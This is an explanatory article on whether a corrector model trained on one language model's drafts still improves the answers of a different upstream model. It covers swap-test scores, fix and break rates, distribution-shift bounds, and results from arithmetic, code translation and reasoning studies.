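# Transfer of a trained corrector across different upstream language models

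## What a corrector is and what it means for it to transfer

A corrector is a language model trained to improve the answers of another language model, called the upstream model. It reads a prompt and the upstream model's draft answer, then writes a revised answer. The upstream model's weights stay unchanged, and running the corrector doesn't require access to them. Researchers have trained correctors to fix arithmetic, grammar, output formats and toxic language. Some of these correctors were more than a hundred times smaller than the upstream model.

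A corrector is trained on drafts from particular models, called the source models. It may well later be used on drafts from another model, since new models appear every few months and many users switch between several. Retraining the corrector for each one would require collecting new drafts and corrections. A corrector transfers if it improves the new model's answers without retraining. Researchers check this with a swap test, in which they replace the upstream model at test time and leave the corrector unchanged.

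### A draft and its correction

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained correctors on several tasks, among them school arithmetic in which the answer is a short Python program. In one problem Jennifer needs 20 minutes to groom each of her two dachshunds and grooms them every day. How many hours does this take her in 30 days? The upstream model wrote:

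```
a = 20*2
b = a*30
answer = b
print(answer)
```

This prints 1200, which is the right number of minutes. The corrector's version gives 20 hours:

```
a = 20*2
b = a*30
c = b/60
answer = c
print(answer)
```

The corrector kept the draft's plan and added one division. Much of the method's appeal comes from cases like this, where a wrong draft contains most of a right answer, which a model starting from scratch would throw away.

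### The two-part model

Welleck and colleagues write the combination of upstream model and corrector as a single probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y | y₀, x)

Here x is the prompt, y₀ the draft and y the final answer. The first factor, p₀(y₀ | x), is the probability that the upstream model writes the draft y₀ when given x. The second, pθ(y | y₀, x), is the probability that the corrector turns this draft into y. Training changes only the corrector's weights, θ. The sum runs over every draft the upstream model could write, so p(y | x) is the total probability that the final answer is y. A sum over all possible texts cannot be computed, so in practice the upstream model writes one draft and the corrector writes one revision of it.

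Welleck and colleagues call the generator and corrector together a self-corrector, which can mislead because the two may be quite different networks. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, uses the clearer term "cross-model correction" when one model revises another's output, and it includes small trained correctors of large proprietary models in this category.

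In the formula, replacing the upstream model p₀ with a new model p₁ leaves the corrector's factor unchanged. For any given prompt and draft, the corrector is as good or as bad as it was before, and only the frequency of each draft changes. The combination does well if the new model mostly writes drafts that the corrector handles well, but the formula doesn't guarantee a good result if most of the drafts are of a kind that was rare in training.

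### What the corrector learns from

The training data are triples: a prompt, a draft and a better answer. Write the better answer as y\*. For each triple the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −log pθ(y\* | y₀, x)

and adjusts θ to make it smaller. The loss is near zero when the corrector gives the better answer a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. The prompt and the draft serve only as context. The corrector gets no credit for predicting them.

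Welleck and colleagues got the better answers by sampling many programs for each problem and running them, giving a program the value 1 if it printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Any two programs for the same problem with different values then make a triple, with the worse one as the draft and the better one as the target. The training procedure picks a triple more often when the value improves more and when the two texts are more alike, which favours small repairs like the added division above. The corrector's own outputs also join the pool during training, so it does not learn only from the source model's drafts. To train the corrector *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead had strong models and human annotators rewrite the drafts, and kept a draft as its own target where it was already good enough.

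Some correctors keep the same basic ingredients but change the loss or the input. *Learning to Correct for QA Reasoning with Black-box LLMs* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2024) trains its corrector on pairs of right and wrong reasoning, raising the probability of the right reasoning and lowering that of the wrong. The corrector in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) can read several drafts at once and combine their good parts.

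None of this requires anything from the upstream model except text. Ji and colleagues give the reason in a short derivation. The sum in the two-part model is at least as large as any one of its terms, so p(y\* | x) ≥ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y\* | y₀, x). Taking negative logarithms turns this into

−log p(y\* | x) ≤ −log pθ(y\* | y₀, x) − log p₀(y₀ | x)

The last term does not contain θ, so training can ignore it, which leaves the cross-entropy loss. Training the corrector therefore doesn't require access to the upstream model's probabilities or weights. Kim and colleagues point out that some rival methods need the probability of each output token (a word or piece of a word), and that it is often unrealistic to assume access to those probabilities. Other designs tie the correction to one generator from the start. *BackPlay* (2026) trains a small correction head on the errors of a single frozen generator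 and uses it with that same generator at deployment.

One can attach a text-to-text corrector to any model that returns text, but the corrector may not help. The same inequality holds for a new upstream model p₁, except that the term the training ignored is now −log p₁(y₀ | x). This term may be very large, because the new model might almost never write the drafts in the training set. The bound was already loose for the original model, since any one long text is improbable even for the model that wrote it. For a different model, the bound guarantees practically nothing, so experiments are needed to find out whether the corrector works.

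### The four scores a swap test needs

Suppose a corrector trained on one model's drafts is used on another model. To judge the result, we need four scores on the same test questions. A is the new upstream model's score alone. T is the score after the transferred corrector revises that model's drafts. R is the score after revision by a corrector retrained on the new model's drafts, with the rest of the training unchanged. N is the score of the corrector's base model (the small model from which training started) when it is trained to answer the questions itself, without drafts.

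| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| T − A | the gain from adding the transferred corrector |
| R − T | the mismatch penalty: what the corrector loses by not having trained on this model's drafts |
| R − A | the part of the headroom that a corrector of this kind can reach |
| T − N | what the drafts add to what the small model could do without them |

Headroom is the improvement still possible on a given set of drafts. Where the score is a percentage of right answers, its outer limit is 100 − A. No real corrector gets that far, which is why R − A is the more useful figure. The first three differences fit together:

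T − A = (R − A) − (R − T)

The gain equals the reachable headroom minus the mismatch penalty. A small gain on a new model can therefore come from a large mismatch penalty or from drafts that were already good, and retraining will help only in the first case. In one arithmetic test by Welleck and colleagues, which let the corrector change only wrong drafts, A was 84.90, T 90.90, R 92.75 and N 49.02. The gain was 6.00 points, which is the reachable headroom of 7.85 minus a penalty of 1.85.

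Many swap tests lack one of the four scores, and what one can conclude depends on which is missing. Without A, one cannot calculate the gain. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports a similar case, using a fixed prompt full of corrections instead of a trained corrector. The prompt was developed with DeepSeek V3 on 60 training problems, then given unchanged to two Claude models. The experiment did not run the Claude models with an empty prompt, so the paper uses it only to claim compatibility between model families and relies on separate learning curves for the size of the gain.

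R is the score most often missing, because measuring it requires training a second corrector. In *DICE*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a small corrector on drafts from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, to put answers into a strict format without degrading their content. They then ran it on drafts from three other models and found gains, but they did not train a new corrector on those drafts, so the mismatch penalty is unknown.

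Similar penalties predate language-model correctors. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) studies classifiers that learn from reviews of one kind of product and then judge reviews of another. It defines "transfer loss" as the error of the transferred classifier minus the error of a baseline trained on the target products. Because that baseline is a plain linear classifier, a method can have a negative transfer loss simply by being better than a linear classifier. The mismatch penalty avoids this problem by comparing a corrector with a retrained copy of itself. However, a strong upstream model makes few mistakes, so a corrector retrained on its drafts may see few wrong ones to learn from, and R may then be too low.

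An easier way to estimate headroom is to see how much scores improve when an oracle picks the best of several drafts. Vernikos and colleagues sampled several drafts per input and had the oracle pick the one closest to the reference text. On grammar correction, this raised Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 59.92 to 63.88 on the standard score. The oracle can't edit the drafts, though, so a corrector can do better. On a task of writing restaurant descriptions from data, the oracle raised PaLM from 35.1 to 37.1 on ROUGE-2, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while the trained corrector reached 45.6.

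N is the easiest of the four to forget, and leaving it out can make a corrector look far better than it is. On the restaurant task, for example, Vernikos and colleagues put their corrector, trained on PaLM's drafts, behind OpenAI's Codex, and the ROUGE-2 score rose from 34.2 to 44.8. But the corrector's base model, a T5 with 250 million parameters, scored 45.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same task with no drafts. On ROUGE-L, a second overlap measure, the two were about level, 53.0 against 52.8. The small model was already good at the task, and Codex's drafts added almost nothing.

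Drafts can even lower accuracy. On Chinese medical exam questions, Li and colleagues' corrector raised Llama-3-8B's score from 39.8% to 48.6%, but a model the same size as the corrector, fine-tuned to answer the same questions without a draft, scored 71.2%. The corrector had probably learned to keep the answers it found in drafts, which was sensible with Qwen2.5-72B, a much better model on this exam.

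This fits a general complaint in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues. Cross-model correction cannot show that a model can fix its own mistakes, because a different model fixes them. It can show that the final answers are better than those of other methods, but only if the comparison includes strong alternatives, and a fine-tuned small model is the obvious one.

### Weaker, stronger, different, newer

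The new upstream model can differ from the source models in several ways, and they do not pose the same problem.

A weaker model leaves more room for improvement because its drafts contain more errors, though some of these may be of kinds the corrector did not see in training. A large gain here is not very informative without N, because a competent corrector can produce one by replacing bad drafts with its own answers.

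A stronger upstream model leaves fewer errors to fix, so the corrector's own mistakes, where it makes a right draft wrong, matter more. "Stronger" here means better at the task, which a larger model isn't always. In the test by Welleck and colleagues, GPT-3, with roughly 175 billion parameters and a few examples in its prompt, solved 46.70% of the mixed arithmetic problems. A fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 49.02%, so GPT-3 was the weaker upstream model for that corrector.

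A model from another family has different training data and habits of phrasing, and may lay out its reasoning differently even when it is no better or worse. The mismatch penalty should therefore be clearest when the new model comes from another family. Few swaps isolate this penalty, because changing the family usually changes the model's strength too. Vernikos and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time by moving from PaLM with 62 billion parameters to PaLM with 8 or 540 billion.

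Outside research, the most common swap is perhaps to a later version of the same model. Users of a closed model do not always choose this swap, because the provider can replace the model behind an existing service. The corrector then receives drafts from a model it was not trained for. The new drafts will often resemble the old ones in style, so the mismatch penalty may be small. But if the new version makes fewer mistakes, there is less left to correct, and the gain measured on the old version is a poor guide to the gain on the new one. Finding the new gain requires measuring A and T again.

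## How a new upstream model changes the errors a corrector meets

Swapping the upstream model changes the drafts but not the prompts. This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model receives inputs from a different probability distribution than the one it trained on. The corrector trained on drafts from the source model's distribution, p(y₀ | x), and now receives drafts from the new upstream model's distribution, q(y₀ | x). The right answer to a prompt doesn't depend on which model wrote the draft, so a good correction still has to reach the same answer from a different draft.

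### What changes in the drafts

A new upstream model most obviously changes the share of drafts that are already correct. In arithmetic tests by Welleck and colleagues, more than half of GPT-3's drafts needed fixing, compared with about 15% of drafts from a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The kinds of error change too. Jennifer's dog-grooming program had a unit error, minutes instead of hours. Another draft from the same work has a logic error: Mrs. Wilsborough has saved $500 and buys two concert tickets at $100 each and three at $50 each, but the program prints the $350 she spends instead of the $150 she has left. The corrector repaired both programs, but it may not repair both kinds of error equally often. A stronger model probably confuses units less, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in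 models that revise their own answers. The most accurate model, at 94%, fixed 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%.

A new upstream model can affect a corrector in ways unrelated to whether its drafts are correct. It may write longer drafts than a small corrector can process. It may refuse to answer, which leaves the corrector nothing to edit. It may output only a final answer where the source model showed its reasoning, so a corrector that learned to find the faulty line in a worked solution has no lines to check. Unfamiliar phrasing or layout could also make a correct draft resemble the incorrect ones from training.

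Extra text in the prompt can by itself make a model break many more correct programs. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), the open model Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. Given only the task and the program, Llama broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, another open model, it broke 100. The tasks, programs and core instruction were the same both times. Llama had no special training as a corrector, so a trained one may be less affected.

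### A bound on the damage

A standard inequality limits how much a shift can change the corrector's results. Let ℓ(x, y₀) be the corrector's expected loss on a given draft, and suppose it always lies between 0 and some maximum M. The total variation distance between the two models' drafts for a prompt is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y₀ | x) − q(y₀ | x)|

where the sum runs over all possible drafts. The distance is 0 if both models write every draft equally often, and 1 if they have no drafts in common. The bound is then

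|E_q[ℓ] − E_p[ℓ]| ≤ M · TV(p, q)

where E_p and E_q are averages over drafts from p and q. To see why it holds, look at which drafts become more frequent after the swap. Together they gain a probability of exactly TV(p, q), and the remaining drafts lose the same amount. The average loss rises most if every draft that gains has loss M and every draft that gives way had loss 0, and then it rises by M · TV(p, q). The opposite case gives the largest possible fall. Averaging over prompts extends the result to a whole test set.

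If the loss is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, M is 1, and a distance of 0.1 means the error rate after correction can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the distance between two language models is usually close to 1 for any text longer than a few words. Suppose a draft has 200 places where either of two equivalent wordings could appear. The source model uses the first wording 50% of the time, the new model uses it 60% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others. The distance is already about 0.85, so the bound allows the error rate to change by about 85 percentage points, even though the wording doesn't affect the answer.

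Comparing kinds of draft instead of exact texts gives a tighter bound. Suppose drafts are either correct, contain a unit error or contain a logic error, and the corrector does equally well on all drafts within each kind. Then only the share of each kind matters, and the distance between the two upstream models' shares can be small. But this requires knowing which differences between drafts don't affect the corrector's performance, and only testing can show that.

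The bound applies to gains as well as losses, because a shift can also help. If the new model writes more of the drafts that the corrector handles well, including correct drafts that it leaves unchanged, the final answers will be better than they were with the source model. The corrector still may not be worth using, since the new model might have done better without it.

### Fix rate, break rate and the break-even accuracy

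Whether the corrector helps depends on how many wrong drafts it makes right and how many right drafts it makes wrong. Let a be the share of drafts that are right. The fix rate f is the share of wrong drafts that the corrector makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. A final answer can be right in two ways: the draft was right and the corrector kept it right, or the draft was wrong and the corrector fixed it. Adding the two gives the accuracy after one pass:

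a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a leaves the gain:

a′ − a = (1 − a)f − ab

This is positive when (1 − a)f is larger than ab. Moving the terms with a to one side turns the condition into

a < f / (f + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A corrector with these two rates helps an upstream model below that accuracy and harms one above it.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) already split self-correction into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula from the law of total probability and used it to predict accuracy over repeated rounds. The formula always holds when a, f and b all come from the same drafts, but it becomes a prediction that can fail once someone measures f and b on one set of drafts and applies them to another.

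Reitich rewrites the condition as f > b · a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) rises from 3 when the upstream model is 75% accurate to 19 when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a corrector that breaks more than one correct draft in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the same formula and points out that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

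Reitich also gives real counts for a model that solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with another model's worked solutions in the prompt. Llama 3.2 got 419 right alone. With Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of the right ones, so f was 39.5%, b was 27.2% and the break-even accuracy was 59%. Llama's accuracy alone was 83.8%, well above break-even, and it fell to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral got 173 right alone, then fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of the right ones. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, close to Llama's accuracy alone, so Mistral may have done little more than adopt Llama's answers. Neither model is a trained corrector, but the formula still applies, and both rates changed greatly when the models swapped roles.

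Finding f and b requires knowing whether each draft was right before and after correction, because the totals give only the difference between fixes and breaks. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school maths problems, and the number right fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17, so the fix rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even with complete records, nine wrong answers are too few to measure a fix rate well, and a strong upstream model will rarely make many more errors unless the test set is large.

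### One corrector behind two models

An invented example shows how one corrector can help a small model and harm a larger one. Suppose it fixes 50% of unit errors and 10% of logic errors, and breaks 5% of right drafts, whichever model wrote them. The small model is 60% accurate, and 60% of its errors are unit errors. The larger model is 85% accurate, and only 20% of its errors are unit errors. All the other errors are logic errors. On 2,000 problems this gives:

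| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Right drafts broken (5%) | 60 | 85 |
| Unit errors | 480 | 60 |
| Unit errors fixed (50%) | 240 | 30 |
| Logic errors | 320 | 240 |
| Logic errors fixed (10%) | 32 | 24 |
| Right after correction | 1,412 | 1,669 |
| Accuracy before and after | 60% → 70.6% | 85% → 83.45% |

The overall fix rate is the average of the fix rates for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. This gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% for the small model and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% for the larger one. The break-even accuracy therefore drops from 87.2% to 78.3%, while the upstream model's accuracy rises from below break-even to above it.

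The gain falls from 10.6 points to −1.55, mostly because the larger model is more accurate. If the larger model made the same mix of errors as the small one, f would still be 34% and the corrector would raise accuracy from 85% to 85.85%, a gain of 0.85 points. The harder mix of errors lowers the result by another 2.4 points, which turns the gain into a loss.

Whether those 2.4 points are a mismatch penalty depends on how many of them retraining would recover. Suppose a corrector retrained on the larger model's drafts fixed 30% of the logic errors, with its other rates unchanged. Its overall fix rate would return to 34%, and the whole 2.4 points would be a penalty for not having seen enough such errors. If the logic errors are too hard for a corrector of this size, retraining would recover nothing, so the penalty would be zero and correction could improve the drafts less than one would expect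 from the number of errors.

The example also shows that the total variation bound doesn't indicate whether the corrector improves on the drafts. The shares of right drafts, unit errors and logic errors are 60%, 24% and 16% for the small model and 85%, 3% and 12% for the larger one, a distance of 0.25. The bound therefore allows the error rate after correction to differ by up to 25 points between the two models. It falls from 29.4% with the small model to 16.55% with the larger one, but only 15% of the larger model's drafts were wrong before correction, so the corrector adds errors overall.

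People often know only an overall fix rate and break rate, and Reitich tested how well these predict results on a different mix of problems. The test used arithmetic problems with five depths of nested operations, and Mistral again solved them with Llama's solutions in its prompt. When the mix of depths matched the data used to estimate the rates, the overall rates predicted final accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When all the problems had a single depth, the average prediction error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8 points. This test changed the mix of problems rather than the upstream model, but an overall fix rate estimated on one model's drafts mispredicts results on another's in the same way.

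### Fixed drafts and changing drafts

The best-known experiment on this kind of shift concerns self-correction, where one model writes a draft and then revises it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) investigated why fine-tuning on examples of corrections does so little for self-correction. They collected answers by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, paired wrong answers with right ones, and fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs. This was a variant of Welleck and colleagues' method without a separate corrector.

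The paper tracks how often the model corrected a wrong first attempt during training, using two sets of first attempts. Gemini wrote one set before fine-tuning began, and that set stayed fixed. The model in training wrote the other, so those attempts changed as its weights changed. On the fixed attempts, the share of problems corrected rose during training, steeply on the training problems and slightly on held-out ones. On the model's own attempts, it fell substantially. The paper plots these results without listing the values, but the scale for held-out problems runs only from 2% to 10%, so the model corrected few of them in either case.

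The change in first-attempt accuracy explains almost none of the drop in the curves. They show corrections as a share of all problems, which is (1 − a)f in the notation above, so they could fall if first attempts improved, but first-attempt accuracy was 52.6% before fine-tuning and 52.4% after it. The model also had not simply stopped making changes, because the same weights revised both sets at each point in training.

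Fine-tuning mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Before fine-tuning, a second attempt fixed 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%, which lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After fine-tuning, it fixed 5.4% and broke 3.6%, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 54.2%. The share of wrong answers fixed (f) rose from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the share of right answers broken (b) fell from 30.0% to 6.9%.

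A second comparison, on code, used Gemini 1.0 Pro. After fine-tuning, the model repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of wrong programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But on its own programs for another benchmark, HumanEval, a second attempt lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the original model had gained 3.0 points. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a model should train on its own current attempts. The two results are hard to compare because the problems differ and the PaLM 2 set contains no correct programs to break. Newly broken programs don't fully explain the worse result on HumanEval, though, because fine-tuning also lowered the fix rate on the model's own wrong programs, from 17.1% to 9.8%. Training helped with PaLM 2's errors even though a different model had produced the training drafts.

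The clearest numbers come from an experiment that Kumar and colleagues added in the 2025 version of the paper. Their reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, keeps drawing new first attempts from the model as it changes. On MATH, its second attempts raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Without the newly drawn first attempts, accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.6%. The gain shrank from 4.4 points to 0.2, although both versions had nearly the same room for improvement.

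These figures do not carry over directly to a separate corrector. In self-correction, the model that wrote the wrong answer must also detect the error, and the faulty reasoning that spoiled the first attempt will often spoil the second. This may explain some of the drop on the model's own attempts, and a separate corrector need not share the upstream model's faulty reasoning. However, the drafts in this experiment came from one model before and during fine-tuning, and switching to another model family can change the drafts much more.

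### The same shift with a separate corrector

Measurements with separate correctors are scarcer, and the closest ones come from somewhat different systems. One comes from *BackPlay*, which uses a diffusion language model as its generator. The model starts from a row of blanks and fills in several tokens at each step. A correction head scores the tokens already written and turns doubtful ones back into blanks for the generator to refill. To test how much the training errors matter, *BackPlay* also trained a second head on texts with randomly chosen tokens in place of the generator's own mistakes.

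On school maths problems, with three tokens per step, the generator alone scored 61.26% (A). The head trained on random errors raised this to 63.61% (T), and the head trained on the generator's own errors raised it to 70.81% (R). The reachable headroom (R − A) was therefore 9.55 points, and the mismatch penalty (R − T) was 7.20 points. With one token per step, the generator alone scored 75.44% and the penalty was only about one point.

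The head trained on random tokens seems to have hardly ever intervened. Each blanked token means extra work for the generator, which needed 52.3 runs per answer without correction, 52.7 with this head, and 65.7 with the head trained on the generator's own errors. Even blanking tokens at random worked better, scoring 66.64%. A random token is usually obviously wrong, while a generator's mistakes look plausible in context, so a head trained only on random tokens will miss them. Language models don't write random tokens, so swapping one for another should normally hurt performance less than this.

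A milder shift in the same work did almost no harm. Using a smaller generator, the experimenters compared a head trained on a frozen generator with one trained while the generator was still changing. Correction added 2.13 points with the frozen generator and 2.06 with the changing one. The frozen system scored higher overall, 63.46% to 62.62%, but nearly all of that gap comes from the generator, which got slightly worse during joint training.

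*Failing Forward* (2024), which studies correctors for speech recognition transcripts, found no improvement when the corrector had trained on a dataset from a different domain. The change of domain altered the subject matter as well as the errors, whereas swapping the upstream model changes only the drafts.

*LEDGE* (2026) tests an actual swap, using image generators. A critic writes an instruction for changing an image, and a separate editor carries it out. The critic was trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. When applied to images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, by 4.0 points. It repaired 109 images and spoiled 16, a break rate of 1.0%. Instructions from an oracle raised the score by 9.1 points, so a better critic could gain more, but retraining on the newer model's images probably wouldn't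 close the whole gap. The same automatic detector supplied the critic's training signal and graded the results, which may somewhat overstate the critic's performance.

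## Swapping the upstream model in mathematics, code and text tasks

Most swap tests in mathematics and code give the corrector only wrong drafts, so they measure how often it fixes them but not how often it would damage correct ones. In the tests on grammar, restaurant descriptions and toxic language, the corrector rewrites every draft, so any damage to good drafts lowers the score. A gain of six points therefore means less in an arithmetic test than in a grammar test.

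### Arithmetic

Welleck and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter arithmetic corrector on programs written by GPT-Neo, an open model of the same size that they had fine-tuned on the task. At test time they replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-3, and then with GPT-3 Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They used problems from Multitask, which mixes short word problems from four collections, and GSM8K, which contains harder school problems that take several steps. An oracle checked every draft against the right answer, and the corrector revised only the wrong ones.

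With a break rate of zero, the gain is simply (1 − a)f, so dividing it by the share of wrong drafts gives the fix rate:

| Problems | Upstream model | Before (%) | After (%) | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | GPT-Neo (source model) | 49.02 | 78.24 | 57% |
| Multitask | GPT-3 | 46.70 | 80.00 | 62% |
| Multitask | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90 | 90.90 | 40% |
| Multitask | GPT-3 Instruct, retrained corrector | 84.90 | 92.75 | 52% |
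| GSM8K | GPT-Neo (source model) | 8.57 | 24.22 | 17% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | 6.96 | 24.30 | 19% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80 | 45.00 | 13% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 Instruct, retrained corrector | 36.80 | 45.92 | 14% |

GPT-3 and GPT-Neo are about equally accurate on these problems. The corrector fixed a slightly larger share of GPT-3's errors, although its original training drafts all came from GPT-Neo. One reason may be that GPT-3's prompt contained a few solved examples, which probably made its programs look like those in the training data.

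GPT-3 Instruct makes far fewer errors, and the corrector fixed a smaller share of them. On Multitask, that share fell from 57% to 40%, and retraining the corrector on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts raised it to 52%. About 70% of the drop therefore came from not having trained on those drafts. The rest presumably came from harder errors. On GSM8K, the drop was smaller, and retraining recovered only about a third of it.

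The mismatch penalty in final accuracy is 0.92 points on GSM8K, half the 1.85 points on Multitask. The transferred corrector kept 90% of the retrained corrector's gain on GSM8K and 76% on Multitask.

Both penalties come from differences of only about ten problems, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the published Multitask percentages are multiples of 1/510, so the test set probably has 510 problems, and GPT-3 Instruct got 77 of them wrong. The transferred corrector fixed about 31 of these and the retrained one 40. On GSM8K, the transferred corrector fixed about 108 of 834 wrong drafts and the retrained one about 120.

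The training method may also keep the penalty low. A corrector's own outputs were added to its training pool, so even the one that started from GPT-Neo's drafts had trained on programs that GPT-Neo didn't write.

### The same corrector without an oracle

Someone who uses a corrector on new arithmetic problems doesn't know which drafts are wrong. Without the oracle to identify them, this corrector might well have made GPT-3 Instruct's answers worse.

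Welleck and colleagues ran the corrector on GPT-Neo's drafts in two ways, revising either every draft or only the wrong ones. On Multitask, accuracy was 73.53% when it revised every draft and 78.24% when it revised only the wrong ones. The difference comes from the correct programs it broke, about 24 out of 250 (9.6%). On GSM8K, the two scores were 21.26% and 24.22%, and the corrector broke about 39 of GPT-Neo's 113 correct programs (35%).

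If the corrector broke GPT-3 Instruct's correct programs at the same rates, accuracy would fall from 84.9% to 82.7% on Multitask and from 36.8% to 32.3% on GSM8K. To improve accuracy, it would need a break rate below 7.1% on Multitask and below 22% on GSM8K.

The corrector's true break rates on GPT-3 Instruct's output are unknown. They could be lower, since a better model may write cleaner programs that the corrector changes less often. But GPT-Neo's 113 right answers on GSM8K were presumably to the easiest problems, and the corrector still spoiled a third of them. GPT-3 Instruct also solves harder problems that a small corrector can't solve itself, and the corrector may be more likely to spoil those answers.

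### Code translation

Correcting only the wrong drafts is more realistic in code, because a programmer with tests can run them to find the programs that fail. *Rectifier* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2024) trained a corrector with 220 million parameters to repair programs that language models had translated between C++, Java and Python. Each training pair was a failed translation and a version people had repaired by hand with small changes.

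The translations came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three open models that specialise in code: StarCoder, CodeGen and CodeLlama. Yin and colleagues trained a corrector on the errors of three of these models and tested it on all the errors of the fourth, repeating this until each model had been the new one. Every model attempted the same 2,198 translations. Adding up the results over both datasets and all language pairs gives:

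| New upstream model | Translations right before correction | Failed translations | Repaired | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.2% | 809 | 149 | 18.4% |
| CodeLlama | 44.5% | 1,219 | 127 | 10.4% |
| StarCoder | 39.2% | 1,337 | 154 | 11.5% |
| CodeGen | 10.1% | 1,977 | 173 | 8.8% |

The fix rate was highest for the strongest model, the reverse of the pattern with GPT-3 Instruct. The kinds of error each model made explain this fairly well. Four annotators sorted all 5,342 failures by cause, and 43.9% of ChatGPT's involved handling data, such as a Python program that reads one number from a line containing two. Other models make the same mistakes, and the repair is often a single line. Failures that come from a model's own limits, such as repeating code endlessly or writing in the wrong language, made up 0.7% of ChatGPT's failures but between 14% and 21% of the other models',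 and a corrector can do little to fix them.

The fix rate also varied widely by task. On ChatGPT's translations from Python to Java, the corrector repaired 43.2% of the failures in one dataset and 20.0% in the other. For Python to C++ in the second dataset, where the tests were more thorough, it repaired only 4.6%. An average over tasks is therefore a poor guide to any one task. Among CodeLlama's failures, the corrector repaired 13.5% of the programs that didn't compile, but only 7.1% of those that ran and gave wrong output.

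These fix rates may be too high. All four models translated the same source programs, and the data split that Yin and colleagues describe doesn't keep training programs out of the test set. CodeGen failed on 90% of its translations, so when ChatGPT failed on a program, CodeGen had usually failed on it too. The corrector tested on ChatGPT would then often have trained on a correct translation of the same program, and it may have reproduced some of those translations from memory instead of correcting the errors.

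Yin and colleagues take the results as evidence that one corrector can serve any language model. The repairs show that different models share some errors. However, the experiment didn't compare each corrector with one trained on the new model's own errors, so it can't show how much worse each corrector performed because it hadn't seen those errors.

### Reasoning drafts from Mistral and Qwen

*DCGC* (Oh, Lee and Lee, 2026) includes a more recent swap test with a much larger corrector, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. Like the generator in *BackPlay*, LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It was fine-tuned to write solutions with a flawed draft as an aid. Half of the fine-tuning method is ordinary problem solving without a draft.

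At each step the corrector makes three sets of predictions: one with no context, one with the problem alone, and one with the problem and the draft. The final prediction combines them. Let C_problem be the highest probability that the model gives any token at some position when it has only the problem, and C_joint the same figure when it has the draft too. The extra weight on the draft's influence at that position is

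S = β · max(0, C_joint − C_problem)

where Oh and colleagues set β to 1. If the draft makes the model more confident, its influence grows. If not, the extra weight is zero, although the draft keeps some influence through the joint prediction. This guards against copying a bad draft, but imperfectly, since a wrong draft can also make a model more confident.

For the main tests, Oh and colleagues collected problems that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, had answered wrongly. They then built similar sets from the errors of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. All the sets contain only wrong drafts, so accuracy before correction is 0% and accuracy afterwards is the fix rate. MBPP consists of short Python tasks. The number of wrong drafts is in brackets.

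| Drafts from | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% (216) | 22.3% (282) | 10.7% (216) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0% (224) | 20.9% (292) | 43.8% (495) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.8% (66) | 18.6% (156) | 8.3% (109) |

Oh and colleagues present this as a check that the corrector hadn't merely learned Llama's errors. But of the training drafts, Llama wrote only those for code. The wrong maths solutions came from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset, and the wrong answers to general knowledge questions came from another Qwen model. The Llama row for mathematics therefore doesn't show how well the corrector does on its source model, and the differences between rows can't measure how much performance is lost by switching away from that source.

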